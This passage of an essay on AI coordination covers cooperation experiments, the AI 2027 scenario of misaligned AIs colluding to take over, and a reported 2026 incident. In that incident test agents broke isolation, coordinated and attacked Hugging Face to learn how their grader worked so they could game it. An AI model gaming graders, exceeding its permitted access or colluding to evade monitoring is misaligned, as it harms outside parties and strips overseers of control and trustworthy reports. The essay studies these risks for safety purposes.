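Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds. After each round, the agents could read the opposing program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take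 over the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the initial mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score always took over. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and relied on it much less afterwards, as the agents learned from earlier results. Readable code may therefore have contributed less to cooperation than repeated play did.

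Glass uses plain English instead of code. In his game, one player has 60 units and decides whether to split them equally with another player or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents to work out whether the first player would share. Glass tried nine strategies against one another and against their own copies. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and eight of the nine shared with it. The strategy that always shared finished second to last, with five strategies sharing with it, and the strategy that never shared finished last, with only one sharing with it. Glass chose these strategies himself, so the results don't show what AI systems would choose. But they suggest that rivals who can't read each other's neural networks could rely on each other's stated policies instead, if they had some way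 to tell whether a system followed its policy.

Language models have been less successful at sharing resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game in which many agents harvest a shared resource, much like a forest. If they all restrain themselves, a full forest grows back completely each round. If only half do, it shrinks to 62.5 per cent of its full size after one round and 42 per cent after two. If none do, it disappears in the first round and never recovers. In GovSim, a similar earlier experiment, most groups of agents failed to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

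More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that models trained to reason step by step tend to rely on others to contribute to a common good. Other models may cooperate without understanding why. In one experiment summarised in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents sometimes contributed as much to a common fund when it returned nothing as when it gave them a return. Such cooperation may disappear once a model learns to calculate its own advantage.

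Copies of the same model might be an exception. If a system can tell that its partner reasons exactly as it does, it can predict that they will make the same choice. It should then cooperate, since each does better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. If this is right, a developer's own systems may cooperate most easily with one another, including against the developer.

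### Whom would the agreement serve?

Two AIs could act as unusually trustworthy negotiators for their developers if both were aligned, but misaligned AIs might reach an equally reliable agreement that served neither developer.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people, because people couldn't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so couldn't take part in their agreements. He also thinks developers couldn't stay safe by setting such AIs against one another, because once the AIs could reason about each other's code, they could probably behave as a single agent.

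His argument depends on how much the AIs would lose by excluding people. Suppose two AIs and humanity could split 100 units equally, getting about 33 each. If the AIs could take everything without a struggle, each would get 50. But if human resistance would destroy 40 units, each AI would get only 30, so even a selfish AI would do better by sharing. People can offer more, and resist more effectively, while they still control the data centres and the electricity supply.

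*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such a deal. In one ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI are both secretly misaligned. They negotiate what seems to be a peace treaty between their countries and jointly design a successor to enforce it. Both governments welcome the successor, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals and later kills nearly everyone. This is essentially Dai's merger, with the humans' consent obtained by fraud. In the other ending, the American AI is aligned, and the Chinese AI betrays its makers in return for a share of distant resources. This deal helps prevent disaster because one of the negotiators is on the humans' side.

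The scenario is a story, so it shows at most that such a deal is conceivable. One reply is that AI systems' ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually. Today's systems can't merge, and their early attempts to collude may be clumsy enough for developers to notice. That would help only if developers then responded and the systems didn't mainly learn to hide their collusion better.

Another reply is that rival AIs might betray each other. Suppose a joint takeover has a 40 per cent chance of success, and each of two AIs would gain 50 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Each AI's expected gain is then 20, so if the developers credibly promise 30 to an AI that reports the plot, each will prefer to report it. But if the takeover has an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 40, and each AI will report the plot only if it fears that the other will do so first. This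 is an assurance game, and program equilibrium could give the AIs the assurance they need. Rewards for informers would therefore work best while AIs were weak and couldn't verify each other's intentions.

AIs may also find it harder than people do to punish cheating, because an AI that breaks an agreement could copy itself to another computer and keep running, while a person has only one body for the police to find. Yudkowsky's prediction depends on AIs being able to check each other very well, and the obstacles to that are the same whether their agreement would help or harm people.

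Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the AIs to arrange a good outcome. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, reports that he gives humanity roughly a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future than AI takeover. That future would involve international coordination, checks built into hardware, and democratic decisions about what values superintelligent AI should have. AIs could still help to draft an agreement or detect violations, but people would decide its purpose.

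### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how AI agents might cooperate against their developer's wishes. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart during testing, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

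Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they looked for a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought the results would be useful and they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly took part. One agent refused because it recognised the attack as malicious.

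The agents also made and kept promises to one another. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that could benefit only the others. When one hesitated, another urged it to "please honor commit", and it apparently did. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, putting work on hold and vetoing a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then took over. At other times the rules worked badly, as when an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

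None of this required program equilibrium or merged goals. As far as the report shows, no agent verified another's code or made itself unable to break a promise. They didn't need such guarantees because they had little to disagree about (in the race model's terms, their enmity was low). A way to fool the grader would have helped nearly all of them, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's.

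The attack is weak evidence about whether rivals' systems would cooperate, because all the participants were OpenAI models. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and Gemini agents working for competing companies might have had conflicting goals and no reason to trust each other. One researcher also noted that the OpenAI agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, so some of their cooperation could have been a habit that wouldn't extend to unfamiliar agents.

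The attack does show that a developer can't assume its agents will stay independent just because it gave them separate tasks and tried to isolate them. That matters for any plan to have AI systems monitor one another. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem too. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

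In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. A reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. The two views are compatible, because the agents didn't need to be hostile to people to cooperate in ways OpenAI hadn't authorised, and agents with more ambitious goals might find cooperation at least as useful.

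Developers could learn more about rivals' systems by putting agents from several companies in one sealed environment, giving them conflicting goals, and seeing whether they would work together to deceive their graders. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, so a joint experiment would be a fairly small step.
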